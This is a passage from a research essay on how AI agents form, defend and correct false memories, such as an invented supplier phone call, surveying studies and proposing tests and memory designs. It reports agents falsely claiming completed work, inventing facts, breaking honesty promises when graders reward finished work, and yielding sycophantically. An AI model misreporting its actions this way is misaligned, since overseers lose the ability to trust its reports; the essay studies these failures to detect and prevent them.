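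In 48 of the 49, at least some claims the user had never adopted were stored in memory as if the user had. The other stored none of those claims. On average, consolidation gave 17.8% of such claims too much authority, kept 8.2% with their proper status and dropped 74%. About two-thirds of the claims it kept gained too much authority, so the overall rate is low mostly because consolidation dropped so many. The share of all such claims given too much authority ranged from 5% for GPT-5.5 to 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

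When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, the share with too much authority rose to 56%. When they also told the models to preserve who made the claim and how certain that person was, the share fell to 10%, with almost no loss of content. Kwon tried a similar instruction on rumours, and wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, but the agent still acted on statements that had been confidently worded from the start.

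This instruction would do little for the purchasing agent, because its message, "I spoke to the supplier on Monday," contains no doubt to preserve. The doubt was in hidden reasoning that the software may already have dropped. Keeping the source would help more, because "the agent reported a call" is more likely to prompt a check of the log than "supplier contacted."

Some claims enter an agent's memory without the user seeing them, so the user can't correct them at the time. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined personal agents that read messages and news feeds in the background, in the same session they use to talk to the user. It found that something an agent had read this way could enter its long-term memory without a usable record of its source, and that the agent could later treat it as fact when giving advice. The tests used a January 2026 version of one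 agent framework, whose developers have since discussed a partial fix.

### What a later session does with the entry

An agent that retrieves "Supplier contacted Monday" in a later session may have only the wording to judge it by. Kwon tested the effect of wording by putting different versions of the false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five models. A flat statement led to wrong grants in 81% of decisions with every model. A false reference to the "system of record" made no difference, and attributing the claim to a user clearly lowered the rate in only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Saying that nobody had verified the claim reduced wrong grants to 1% or less.

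Among milder hedges, "probably" stopped the two Claude models from wrongly granting requests, but the other three still wrongly granted 24% to 40%. "Reportedly" had no effect in four of the five models. A later session may therefore plan around the call even if the note reads "Supplier reportedly contacted Monday". Stronger models seem to respond better to hedges. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay.

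The models' explanations suggest that some agents notice weak evidence and act on it anyway, while others overlook the weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 commented on the weak evidence in 18 of the 19 cases where it granted access based on a claim marked "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned it in theirs. A stricter rule about when to act might help an agent that notices the doubt, but one that overlooks it would need a more prominent warning.

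Kwon labeled stored entries as unverified and tested this warning on both false and correct entries.

| Model | Wrong grants without label | Wrong grants with label | Correct entries needlessly escalated with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

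For the Claude models, the label prevented many errors but also made a correct memory much less useful. For GPT-4o mini, it prevented no errors and caused needless escalations. Telling the models not to trust the entry stopped every wrong grant, but they then escalated every correct entry as well, so their escalations did not distinguish false entries from correct ones.

A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three of the models a directory that listed Alice's real clearance, and they made no wrong grants, escalated nothing and still approved legitimate requests. For the purchasing agent, the call log would serve the same purpose. However, Kwon's directory was always right, so the test can't show what happens when the second source is missing entries or repeats the first one's mistake.

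Storing the conversation word for word helps only if the model takes the original wording into account, and of the five models, only Claude Sonnet appeared to. It made no wrong grants when it could see the original remark, while the other four did as badly as they had with the rewritten version.

Zhan and colleagues also tested how models act on memories. With the memory's source removed, models took a prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and the matching permitted action in 49.4%, so they could not tell the two apart. Describing the source in the memory's text only reduced prohibited actions to 40.5% and raised permitted ones to 53.6%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced prohibited actions to 5.8%, with permitted ones at 53.9%.

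That seems to contradict Kwon's result with warning labels. The results probably differ because "unverified" expresses general doubt without specifying what the model should do, while Zhan's labels state whether it may act. The models in the larger study were also mostly newer.

Such labels would still not expose the invented call. Under Zhan's rules, what the assistant said counts as a trusted report and ranks above what a tool returned. That makes sense for Zhan's question, which was what the user had approved. But when the question is whether a call took place, what the tool returned should rank higher, because the tool record is better evidence.

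Kwon's study has a single author, and most of its tests use between 16 and 72 constructed decisions. The models ran without randomness, so the percentages describe only those cases, not how often agents make such errors in ordinary use. Most of the models are small or old by late 2026 standards. The general finding that models treat an unqualified statement in memory as fact has better support, because Zhan and colleagues found much the same with other models and tasks.

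### Accurate memories that mislead

A memory can also mislead an agent even when every entry in it is true. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" to mean past experience that the agent misapplies to a new task, not a record of something that never happened.

In one test, a model's memory holds six film reviews, and every positive one carries the tag "[!]". The model then has to judge a negative review with the same tag. If it answers "positive", it has learned to follow the tag rather than the review. Other tests move from film reviews to tweets, or give the model a rule that contradicts what it learned in training.

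The researchers wanted to detect such errors before the model answers. They measured how far a new question shifts the model's internal activity:

Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ)]

Here h is the model's internal activity, M₋ᵢ is the memory with example i left out, qᵢ is the question from that example, q′ is the altered question, and N is the number of examples. The direction of the shift matters more than its size. The warning sign is too little movement towards the new answer when the model should change its answer, as with the tagged negative review, or a shift outside the normal range when the answer should stay the same.

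Given one misapplied memory and one sound one, each chosen at random, the method picked out the misapplied one 76% to 97% of the time in these tests and 72% to 86% on three existing sets of problems. The model's confidence in its answer did much worse, at 50% to 68% in the first group. Tran and colleagues showed that this confidence gives little warning of the problem. Their conclusion that answers alone can't reveal it is too strong, since anyone who knows the right answer can see that the model got it wrong. They ran the main tests on a very small model, with three billion parameters, and the method needs access to internal activity that companies rarely provide.

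The study also found that adding more examples with the same misleading pattern made errors more common. This suggests one way a long and accurate history could produce an invented event. If the purchasing agent's store holds records of 20 late deliveries, each followed by a phone call, the agent may report a call after the 21st even if nobody made one. This would resemble the error of the hospital patients who remember a routine as if it had happened yesterday. The study did not test reports of past events, so this is a guess.

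### When a correction does reach the store

Kwon's two products stored an explicit correction without trouble when it came in the same short conversation, but long histories are harder. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years. They tested separately whether memory systems extract the right facts, update them and use them to answer questions. The table gives results for the shorter of two sets of conversations.

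| Memory system | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Assistant's false claims kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 62% | 37% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| Supermemory | 16% | 82% | 52% |
| Memobase | 5% | 94% | 81% |

The systems rarely made a wrong update. They usually made none, often because they had not stored the original fact. The last column is closer to the invented phone call, since it covers false statements that the assistant made and the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS, which was the best at updating, was the worst at keeping these statements out of memory. Memobase kept most of them out, but it also failed to store 85% of the true facts it should have kept, so it was probably not distinguishing false claims from true ones. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS.

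The best systems now do better than these figures. *MemReader* (2026) reports a model that made 94.6% of the updates correctly on the same conversations and missed 5.1%. Failure to update stored memory is therefore largely avoidable. But these updates record changes in a user's life, such as a new job. Removing an event that never happened may be harder, because there is often no new fact to replace it.

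Many corrections are also indirect. If the supplier writes, "We were wondering when we'd hear from you," the message contradicts Monday's call without mentioning it. *STALE* (2026) tests agents on such conflicts, using 400 scenarios in which later evidence implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. It checks whether the agent can tell that the memory is out of date, whether it rejects a question that assumes the old memory is true, and whether it changes its behaviour without being asked. The last two tests matter because an agent could recognise that a memory is out of date and still use it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognised a user's newer preference but let the old one influence their answer.

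Storing a correction helps only if the agent later retrieves it. The question "Did we contact the supplier on Monday?" resembles both the false entry and its correction, so a search may return either one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this problem with real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. A standard similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions.

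Choosing the newer of the two closest matches put the current fact first 92.5% of the time. But the old version usually remained among the top five results, and one of the two models that read those results answered less accurately than it had without the fix. Overwriting the old entry avoids this, but the software must first recognise that both entries are about the same thing. A common method that compares how similar entries are returned the current fact first for 86% of questions when each entry gave the full name, and for only 51% when later entries used short forms. A correction about "the valve people" might therefore never replace an entry that uses the supplier's registered name.

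If nobody removes a false entry, the agent can save more false entries based on it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a memory store in which a model reads a few records, answers a question from them and saves its answer as a new record, with nothing deleted. In 220 runs that started with 90% false records, 173 stores ended up almost entirely false, 39 mostly recovered and 8 finished in between. The outcomes split because a model was more likely to repeat a falsehood the more false records it read, so an early lead for either true or false records tended to grow.

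Labels showing where each record came from did not change the outcome unless they also distinguished true records from false ones. Admitting only records consistent with the existing store made matters worse because most of the store was false. The simulation picked records at random. Switching to a similarity search changed the share of stores that turned false by 50 percentage points, so the exact proportions would not carry over to a real product.

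Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues point out that a stored error influences an agent's actions, and that the record of those actions can later lead the agent to store the same error again. They found links between old and new stored rules that fit this account, but did not prove that the old rules caused the new ones. If someone deletes the purchasing agent's entry "Supplier contacted Monday" but leaves the production schedule and two emails that mention Friday's delivery "as agreed by phone", the software could write the call back into memory the next time it consolidates the project's messages.

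## Which tests could separate the explanations?

Suppose someone deletes the entry "Supplier contacted Monday", and a week later the purchasing agent reports the call again. It may have read about the call in a leftover email, be lying about unfinished work, or be playing a human buyer who routinely makes phone calls. The reply could be worded the same way in each case, so studying it won't help much. But researchers can save the conversation up to the manager's correction, change one thing, and rerun the agent from that point repeatedly.

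### True and false corrections in pairs

Researchers first need claims that they know to be true or false. A quick way to get them is to write false claims into the agent's earlier messages, but this may make agents look easier to correct than they are. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the action was their own, and that the effect is strongest for actions they actually generated.

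A slower but safer approach is to give agents long jobs and compare their reports with the event log, as *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) does for coding agents. One agent reported that all tests passed, although the log showed only text searches through the test files. Claims that can't be checked against the log, such as a count of modified files that it doesn't record, should be left out of the comparison.

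Each claim then gets a correction, which is false when the claim is true. True and false corrections should use the same wording, for example "I checked, and that call never happened." If the false corrections are vaguer, an agent can do well just by rejecting vague corrections.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) includes the closest existing test. In one part, five Gemini models defended or revised finished reports and calculations. With no special help, they fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts after a valid correction, but they also spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts after a mistaken complaint. A test with only flawed drafts would have shown only the 96% success rate. Most of the mistaken complaints were brief objections without evidence, so the wording may have helped the models distinguish them from valid corrections.

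Another part of the study handles this better. A reviewer complains that a finished program fails one requirement, and a hidden test determines whether the complaint is right, so valid and mistaken complaints can take the same form. A tester could challenge every call the purchasing agent reports in the same words, and only then check which calls took place. However, Bui's models were defending the quality of their work, and nobody seems to have published a paired test like this of an agent's claims about its past actions.

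### A more correctable agent that discriminates worse

In this invented example, a tester challenges two agents about 100 calls they never made and 100 calls they did make.

| | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Right decisions out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent Y | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 115 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

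Y's answer depends much less on whether the correction is right. It looks far more correctable in the first column, but it also gives up 80 real calls.

As in the word-pair test of source monitoring, d′ is z(H) − z(F). Here H is the share of true corrections the agent accepts and F the share of false ones, so d′ measures how well it separates the two. Response bias, written c, describes how ready it is to accept corrections of any kind:

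c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For X, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5. For Y, the values are 1.64 and 0.84, so d′ is about 0.8. An agent tends to stand firm when c is positive and to give in when c is negative.

Suppose a developer tells Y to be more stubborn, until it accepts only 10% of false corrections, as X does. If the instruction changes only Y's bias, Y will accept about 32% of true corrections, compared with 60% for X. Bui saw a similar trade-off when models were given stronger instructions to stand firm: they resisted more mistaken hints but also rejected more valid ones.

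Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a related decision, whether an agent should act. On one benchmark, two models were 65% and 64% accurate, although one rarely used its tool and the other used it in most cases. The researchers could shift some models' readiness to act by altering their internal activity or retraining them, without significantly changing how well the models distinguished cases that called for action from those that didn't. A remedy that makes agents withdraw more claims may therefore not improve their judgement of which claims to withdraw.

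A higher d′ doesn't always make an agent a better employee. If both kinds of error are equally bad, Y does better than X when more than two-thirds of the corrections it receives are true. But when more than 80% are true, an agent that accepts every correction without checking does better than Y. So if managers are nearly always right, a low error rate is weak evidence that an agent checks their corrections.

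Small tests won't settle such comparisons. Even with 100 claims of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference between X and Y runs from about 0.1 to 1.4, and with 20 of each it would easily include zero. Also, z is infinite if an agent accepts every correction. The usual fix, the Hautus adjustment, adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials for each kind of claim before calculating the shares. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses it in a study of whether people can tell AI answers from human ones.

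### Eight changes to the same conversation

Each test below makes one change to the same saved conversation, in which the agent has written, "I spoke to the supplier on Monday." Every version needs many runs, with both true and false corrections.

1. Attribution: present the sentence as the agent's own, as the agent's own with a prominent label that says so, or as another agent's.
2. Event log: hide it, show it to the agent alone, or show it to the agent and mention that the manager can see it too. Some logs should include a real call to the same supplier in March.
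3. Deletion: replace the sentence with neutral text of the same length, then ask whether the agent phoned.
4. Reasoning: keep or remove the hidden reasoning from the turn in which the agent made the claim.
5. Hedging: change the claim, or the stored note, to "I think I spoke to the supplier."
6. Persona: describe the agent as a member of the purchasing team, or as software that works through a fixed list of tools.
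7. Cost of admission: have unfinished work count against the agent, or give full credit for an honest report of it.
8. New session: once the agent has accepted the correction, start again with only its memory store and ask about the supplier in different words.

The next two tables show what the explanations in earlier sections predict about how often the agent defends the false call after a true correction, or asserts it again when asked. A dash means the explanation predicts little change. The explanations in the first table also predict little effect from persona or from what the agent would lose by admitting the error.

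| Change | Source confusion | Failed check on relevance to the present | Attachment to its own statement | Missing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Defends less when a label shows that it wrote the claim | – | Defends less when the claim is another agent's | – |
| Log shown | Defends less | Offers the March call as Monday's | Gives the log less weight than it would against another agent's claim | Defends much less |
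| Claim deleted | Asserts the call less | Still asserts it if the March call is in view | Asserts the call much less | Has no claim left to explain |
| Reasoning kept | Defends less, since the reasoning reveals the invention | – | – | Defends much less |
| Claim hedged | – | – | Defends less | Defends less |
| New session | Repeats the call if the note omits its source | Repeats it if an old call looks current | Doesn't repeat it | Doesn't repeat it |

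| Change | Lying | Role play | Faithful use of a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Defends less when the claim is another agent's | – | – |
| Log shown | Defends less only if the manager can see it | Explains why the log missed the call | Defends less if it trusts the log over its notes |
| Claim deleted | Makes the claim again while it pays | Makes a similar claim with new details | Makes the same claim from the note |
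| Reasoning kept | Defends anyway, perhaps with a plan in the reasoning | Reasons in character | Cites the note in its reasoning |
| Claim hedged | – | – | Becomes about as unsure as the note |
| Persona: software | – | Defends much less | – |
| Admission free | Defends much less | – | – |
| New session | Repeats the call if the incentive remains | Repeats it if the persona remains | Repeats it until someone fixes the note |

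Varying whether the manager can see the log should be especially informative. An agent that honestly misremembers needs to see the log to correct its mistake, and it shouldn't matter who else can see it. An agent that is lying already knows it made no call, so its answer should depend mainly on whether the manager can find out.

Many single results fit two explanations. If an agent defends a claim less when another agent made it, the agent may be attached to its own statements, or it may have been protecting a lie. Suppose, for illustration, that this result has an 80% chance if the cause is attachment and a 60% chance if it is lying. Starting from even odds, the result favours attachment by only 4 to 3. Suppose the researchers then remove any penalty for admitting the error, and the agent still defends its own claim. If that has an 80% chance under attachment and a 10% chance under lying,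 it favours attachment by 8 to 1 on its own. Together, the two results favour attachment by about 11 to 1, assuming they are independent under each explanation.

### Where evidence already exists

Most existing evidence is about how models answer questions or how they first make a false claim. Few of the experiments have an agent defend its memory of an event that never happened.

Kumaran and colleagues ran the cleanest test, which covers attachment. They showed models the same answer both as their own and as another model's. Testing source confusion requires the opposite comparison, with a clearer label on the agent's own words, but so far the evidence is mainly anecdotal. In a conversation published in *FIGS* (2026), a model told a user, "you told me you once asked her", about an exchange with the user's boss that the user had never mentioned. This looks like source confusion, but the model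 was using the invented exchange to reassure the user, so it may have been saying whatever would persuade them.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* provides the best evidence on the event log. Twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed collections of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent saw none of the contents of at least one file it was supposed to review. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, even though its own tool records were in its context. Having the record in context therefore doesn't prevent a false report. But the researchers didn't run a comparison with the record hidden, and nobody challenged the agents afterwards.

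One explanation is that training may have rewarded convincing reports whether or not the work was done. Another is that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and so never learned to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The second explanation is an alternative to lying, because a model trained that way could make false claims without trying to hide anything. Changing the consequences of admitting that the work wasn't done might separate the two explanations.

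There is a well-developed method for deleting a model's earlier replies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which users revealed a task piece by piece, replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. Across five models, scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and by 0.068 with a replacement as long as the original text, so the shorter context did not explain the gain.

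The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. Because the researchers had chosen failures, rerunning the conversations unchanged might also have improved some of them, so a test on false memories should include an unchanged rerun for comparison. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that errors and hallucinations can spread from turn to turn when models reread their replies. Both studies scored later answers, so neither shows whether an agent would stop claiming that a phone call took place once its earlier claim was removed from the conversation.

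The tests on reasoning and hedging are less direct. Wu removed models' stated reasons for a choice, but those reasons were visible text. Kwon varied the hedging in stored claims about Alice's access rights and measured what agents did with them, but the tests included no later argument over whether the claims were true.

Evidence on fabrication for the persona row comes from *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026), in which users described a personal experience and asked the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model invented a personal past, such as pets or a recent breakup, on about 39% of turns. The figure was 22% with a plain assistant prompt and 1% with an instruction ruling out a personal past. An unrelated instruction had no such effect. However, the "no past" instruction forbids the behaviour Chen was counting, so the drop may show obedience as much as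 a change of character. Describing the agent as software without forbidding anything would be a fairer test of role play.

Agents may defend false memories because they expect admitting an error to be penalized. The strongest experiment for testing this explanation comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained copies of a model from OpenAI's o3 training run on invented documents about what its grader rewards. In one task, the model could finish its coding work only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finished work, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These versions had no safety training, and the experiment tested a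 promise rather than a memory, but the same design would work well for testing an agent's disputed memory of a phone call.

OpenAI's confession training, which the company's researchers compare to an "anonymous tip line" (quoted in Willison, 2026), covers the case where admission carries no penalty. We still need a test that presents the same false event in two conditions, with a penalty for admission in only one. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a separate honest persona that developers switch on after the main model has answered. This may be useful for audits, but it changes the persona as well as the penalty, so its confessions couldn't show whether the model had been lying or role-playing.

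Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested the effect of carrying a bad record into a new session. Kwon led models to a wrong total, passed a short note to a new session, and then named the mistake without giving the answer. If the note kept the wrong total but dropped the prices behind it, even the strongest models could not work out the right one. Four of eight models repeated the wrong total, but declined to answer when the note was empty. The tested OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases unless the output format required a number. When it did, they gave the wrong total 72% to 100% of the time if the note contained it, and never if the note was empty. A form with a required "date of last call" box could likewise make a cautious agent look committed to a false memory.

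No one seems to have directly tested the explanation that agents fail to check whether a record is relevant to their claim. A test would need to give an agent a record of a real call in March and a false claim about Monday, then count how often it cites the March call as evidence for the Monday claim.

### What to measure after the first reply

Testers should measure whether the agent accepts a correction and how much detail it adds each time someone challenges it. An honest agent defending a call it really made should add detail too, so testers should also measure what share of the new details match the log. They should repeat the challenge a fixed number of times, because testers who challenge the agent more often will collect more invented details.

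Relapse is the share of accepted corrections after which the false claim returns. Suppose agent X accepts 60 corrections and relapses on 10% of them, while agent Y accepts 95 and relapses on 60%. X has then permanently lost 54 false memories and Y only 38, although Y accepted far more corrections.

A claim can also vanish without anyone correcting it. Choi and colleagues followed two false claims in an agent's running summary. One, about where the agent was, became right and later wrong again. The other, about what was in a metal pot, became ambiguous and then disappeared, though the agent had never recorded that the pot was empty. A test that only searches the summary for the false claim would count the pot claim as corrected, so the tester should also ask the agent directly about the event.

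*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a benchmark for belief revision that records whether an agent accepts or resists each correction and repeats the question later. A changed answer doesn't count as a contradiction if it follows an accepted correction. But the benchmark doesn't specify how to judge contested corrections, and a user can overwrite any weakly held belief without evidence. Without false corrections, an agent like Y could score well.

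The retest also has to cover records derived from the false one. In an example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a false memory listed a traveller as flying Qantas instead of ANA, and a separate summary of the trip repeated the error. If someone deletes only the original memory and the agent repeats the error, it may just be reading the summary accurately.

An agent can disown an event and still act on it later. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and clarified them in a later turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 42.8% of the time when the ambiguous version came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first, with the same information in both cases. The finished work often kept traces of the abandoned interpretation, and the score for these traces was about twice as high in coding tasks as in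 writing tasks (0.256 against 0.125). For the purchasing agent, the tester should check after the apology whether the production schedule still lists Friday.

An agent can even state the truth and act against it in the same reply. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, the correct answer to an arithmetic problem was 61, but the model's memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. The model stated that 61 was correct and still answered 122.

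Confidence should fall more after a true correction than after a false one. When Bui's models received a complaint without evidence, their confidence fell by about the same amount whether their work was right or wrong, so the complaint didn't make them better at judging their work. *GeoContext* (2026) tests whether models can verify claims about locations and separately reports how confident they are when they accept a false one. A test of false memories could do the same for invented calls, since neither Tran's team nor Ranjan and colleagues found that confidence reliably indicated errors.

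### What could distort the results

An agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues used training to give the model beliefs about the grader. When a prompt stated what the grader wanted, some models treated it as a trap and chose whatever they thought an evaluator would approve of. Telling the purchasing agent that "honest reports cost nothing" could have the same effect. Real jobs with ordinary disputes would look less like tests, though they give researchers less control.

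The effect of a question's wording can also be mistaken for caution or stubbornness. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, and also whether it was a mistake. Four of the 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mostly because they preferred to answer "No". A tester should therefore ask both "Did you phone the supplier?" and "Is the report of a phone call wrong?"

An agent might also withdraw a claim because it never knew whether the call happened. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates this from giving way under pressure by first asking the question without pressure. The tester could ask a neutral question about Monday in one copy of the conversation and challenge the agent in another, so that its answer to the neutral question doesn't become another statement to defend.

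Researchers who remove an agent's reasoning should remove only the old reasoning and still let the agent reason about the correction. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), written reasoning protected models' correct answers from pressure more than their wrong ones. Preventing the agent from reasoning about the correction may therefore lower its d′ for reasons unrelated to what it has forgotten.

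Many of these studies use a model as the grader. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the two models they tested. The file-review study used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade agents that included three other Claude models, but software had already worked out which files each agent had seen, so the judge only had to interpret the agent's report. The same approach would also suit disputed phone calls. Partial admissions will still be hard to grade. Chen found that people rating how far a model encouraged users to depend on it agreed well on extreme replies but almost never on those in the middle. Human raters should check a sample of the difficult cases.

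The agent's own account of its motives shouldn't decide between explanations. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 mixed accurate results with three invented claims about a research project. The model admitted the inventions after the author challenged inconsistencies in its account and checked the source documents. It added, "Those weren't errors of memory", and said it had made the statements up to sound complete. That explanation may be true, but the model may also have composed it on the spot, and a model that tends to agree with its critic could make the same confession after an honest mistake.

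Finally, an agent may defend false memories for more than one reason. If letting it admit errors without penalty removes half of its defences and correcting its notes removes most of the rest, neither lying nor a bad record is the whole explanation. Researchers would need to test the two changes separately and together, because an agent may record a lie in its notes and later read it as true.

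## Which memory and checking designs make correction stick?

If the purchasing agent lies about a call on Tuesday and a week later honestly repeats the lie from its own notes, the two errors need different fixes. Confession training might make Tuesday's report more truthful, but it can't remove the false note. Removing the note requires changes to what the software stores, what it checks, and what it withdraws when somebody corrects the agent.

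### Logs the agent cannot edit

When an agent consolidates its memory into summaries, it discards evidence before anyone knows whether that evidence will matter. If the agent's own summary is the only record of an event, checking the agent's account against it only shows whether the agent agrees with itself. An event log avoids this problem if the surrounding software writes it, the agent can search but not change it, and it stays separate from the agent's notes.

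*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) gives some evidence for keeping the raw record. A robot had to find household objects, which moved to other rooms when the resident fell ill. Every memory method adapted during the first illness, but only those that had kept the full history of sightings did better when the illness came back. A week after the resident recovered, the three methods that wrote summaries held 426 notes placing objects in the rooms they had moved to, none of which mentioned the illness. Another method kept both the history and notes. When the researchers told it about the illness, a later update dropped the cause in seven of eight runs.

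A log only helps if something checks the agent's claims against it. In the file-review study, agents falsely claimed to have read everything even though their own tool records were in view, so software should do the checking.

### Matching claimed actions to tool calls

Software can check each claim an agent makes about its past actions by looking for a matching tool call. The call must match the claimed action, the other party and the time period, and its result must show that the action succeeded. For example, "I spoke to the supplier on Monday" requires a completed phone call to that supplier on Monday, so an unanswered call doesn't count. If there is no match, the software holds the message back or stores the claim as unsupported.

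Nobody seems to have published a test of this rule on invented phone calls. Tether, a memory system described later, uses a narrower version. The model that writes Tether's memory may record that software passed a check only if the checking tool returned that result, not because the model reasoned that the software should pass.

A matching call shows only that the call took place, so the manager needs a recording or an email to confirm that the supplier promised Friday. The rule also fails for actions taken outside the logged tools. If the manager phoned from a mobile and asked the agent to note it, the software should report that its logs don't cover that call, because "no such call" would be wrong.

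### Source, time and certainty on every claim

Labelling each stored claim can help keep "the agent reported a call" from becoming "supplier contacted". *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind a claim. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, found that labelled fields survive compression better than bracketed asides. Under tight length limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved a claim's standing only 30% of the time with fields, compared with 14% with asides.

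The entry for the invented call should list the agent's message as the source, Tuesday as the time of the report, and "unverified" as the certainty. The software should fill in the source, because an agent that mistakes its own words for the supplier's would also write the wrong label. The fields take up space, and Kwon's earlier tests showed that warning labels can make some models escalate correct entries too.

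### Checks before a claim enters memory

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat writing something down and accepting it as a belief as separate steps. Their software puts each new record through four checks:

1. The model writing the record must be at least 60% confident, unless the source has very high authority, as a user or a trusted tool does.
2. The record must apply at the current time.
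3. It must not conflict with another record about the same thing. If it does, the software compares their timing and authority, and may set the new record aside for a person to decide.
4. It must not depend on a belief that the software is withdrawing.

An invented call could pass all four checks. The agent may be confident, Monday's call may be the newest information, no entry reads "nobody phoned", and the call doesn't depend on any withdrawn information. The confidence check looks especially weak. When the researchers varied its threshold between 30% and 60%, every safety metric stayed the same, even though the lowest setting was equivalent to having no check.

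*MemTxn* (2026), a different system with a similar name, accepts an update only if its source supports it. This would stop the invented call if the software required a tool record as the source for an action, but not if it accepted the agent's own message.

*MemGuard* (2026) argues that wrongly accepting a memory does more damage than wrongly rejecting one, because a bad memory can recur in later tasks. In two of its audited runs, a checking model wrongly accepted 14 memories. Further safeguards blocked ten, and two influenced the agent without causing a task to fail.

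Checks on memory updates also apply to corrections. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes software that rejects any update that lacks visible evidence and keeps the previous version. This protects a true memory from a forgetful manager, but it could also reject "you never phoned them" from a manager who is right but attaches no evidence.

A rejected claim can also return. In some of the MemTX tests, the software blocked an outdated entry because a newer one had arrived while the agent was working. When the agent tried again, the newer entry was already in the store, so the old claim no longer counted as late and the software checked only its authority. With three of the five models, every memory method tested failed this way. A store therefore needs to record which claims it has rejected and why.

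### Second sources and fresh readers

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested agents whose only source was a shared memory. When the memory held one false belief and no true one, the agents repeated the false belief in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. When it also held a true belief, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and gave both answers in another 46. When it held three or more false beliefs and a single true one, the rate of purely false answers rose to 42%.

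A second source should be independent of the first, which rules out the purchasing agent's own summary, schedule and emails. Before ordering parts based on a Friday delivery, the agent should check the call log or ask the supplier. These checks take time, so it makes sense to reserve them for decisions that are hard to reverse.

MemTX blocks an irreversible action, such as a refund, while relevant beliefs are still waiting for approval. Its strictest setting also requires at least one fully approved belief in the store, but that belief can be unrelated to the action. For the parts order, an approved note about the office's opening hours would meet the requirement. A useful check would have to require approval of the delivery date itself.

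Another option is to have a fresh instance of the model, which never claimed to have phoned anyone, review the dispute. Kumaran's experiments suggest this could help, because the models' attachment to an answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model. But the readers in the shared-memory tests hadn't made the claims either, and they repeated nearly all of them. A reviewer that sees only the agent's notes is no better off than the agent. It needs the disputed claim and the log, and probably shouldn't see the agent's arguments for the claim. A fresh instance may also have the agent's bias toward assuming that buyers phone late suppliers, so a different model might be better. In the shared-memory study, however, all the model families did about equally badly when nothing contradicted the false belief.

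### Storing the reasons for a belief

The designs so far mostly keep a false memory out or help someone notice it. Removing it after the agent has built on it is harder. Jon Doyle described the classic approach in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). Doyle's program stores the reasons for each belief along with the belief, and marks each belief "in" (currently held) or "out". Leaving aside some refinements, the rule is:

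a belief b is in if, for at least one stored reason R, every belief in R is in

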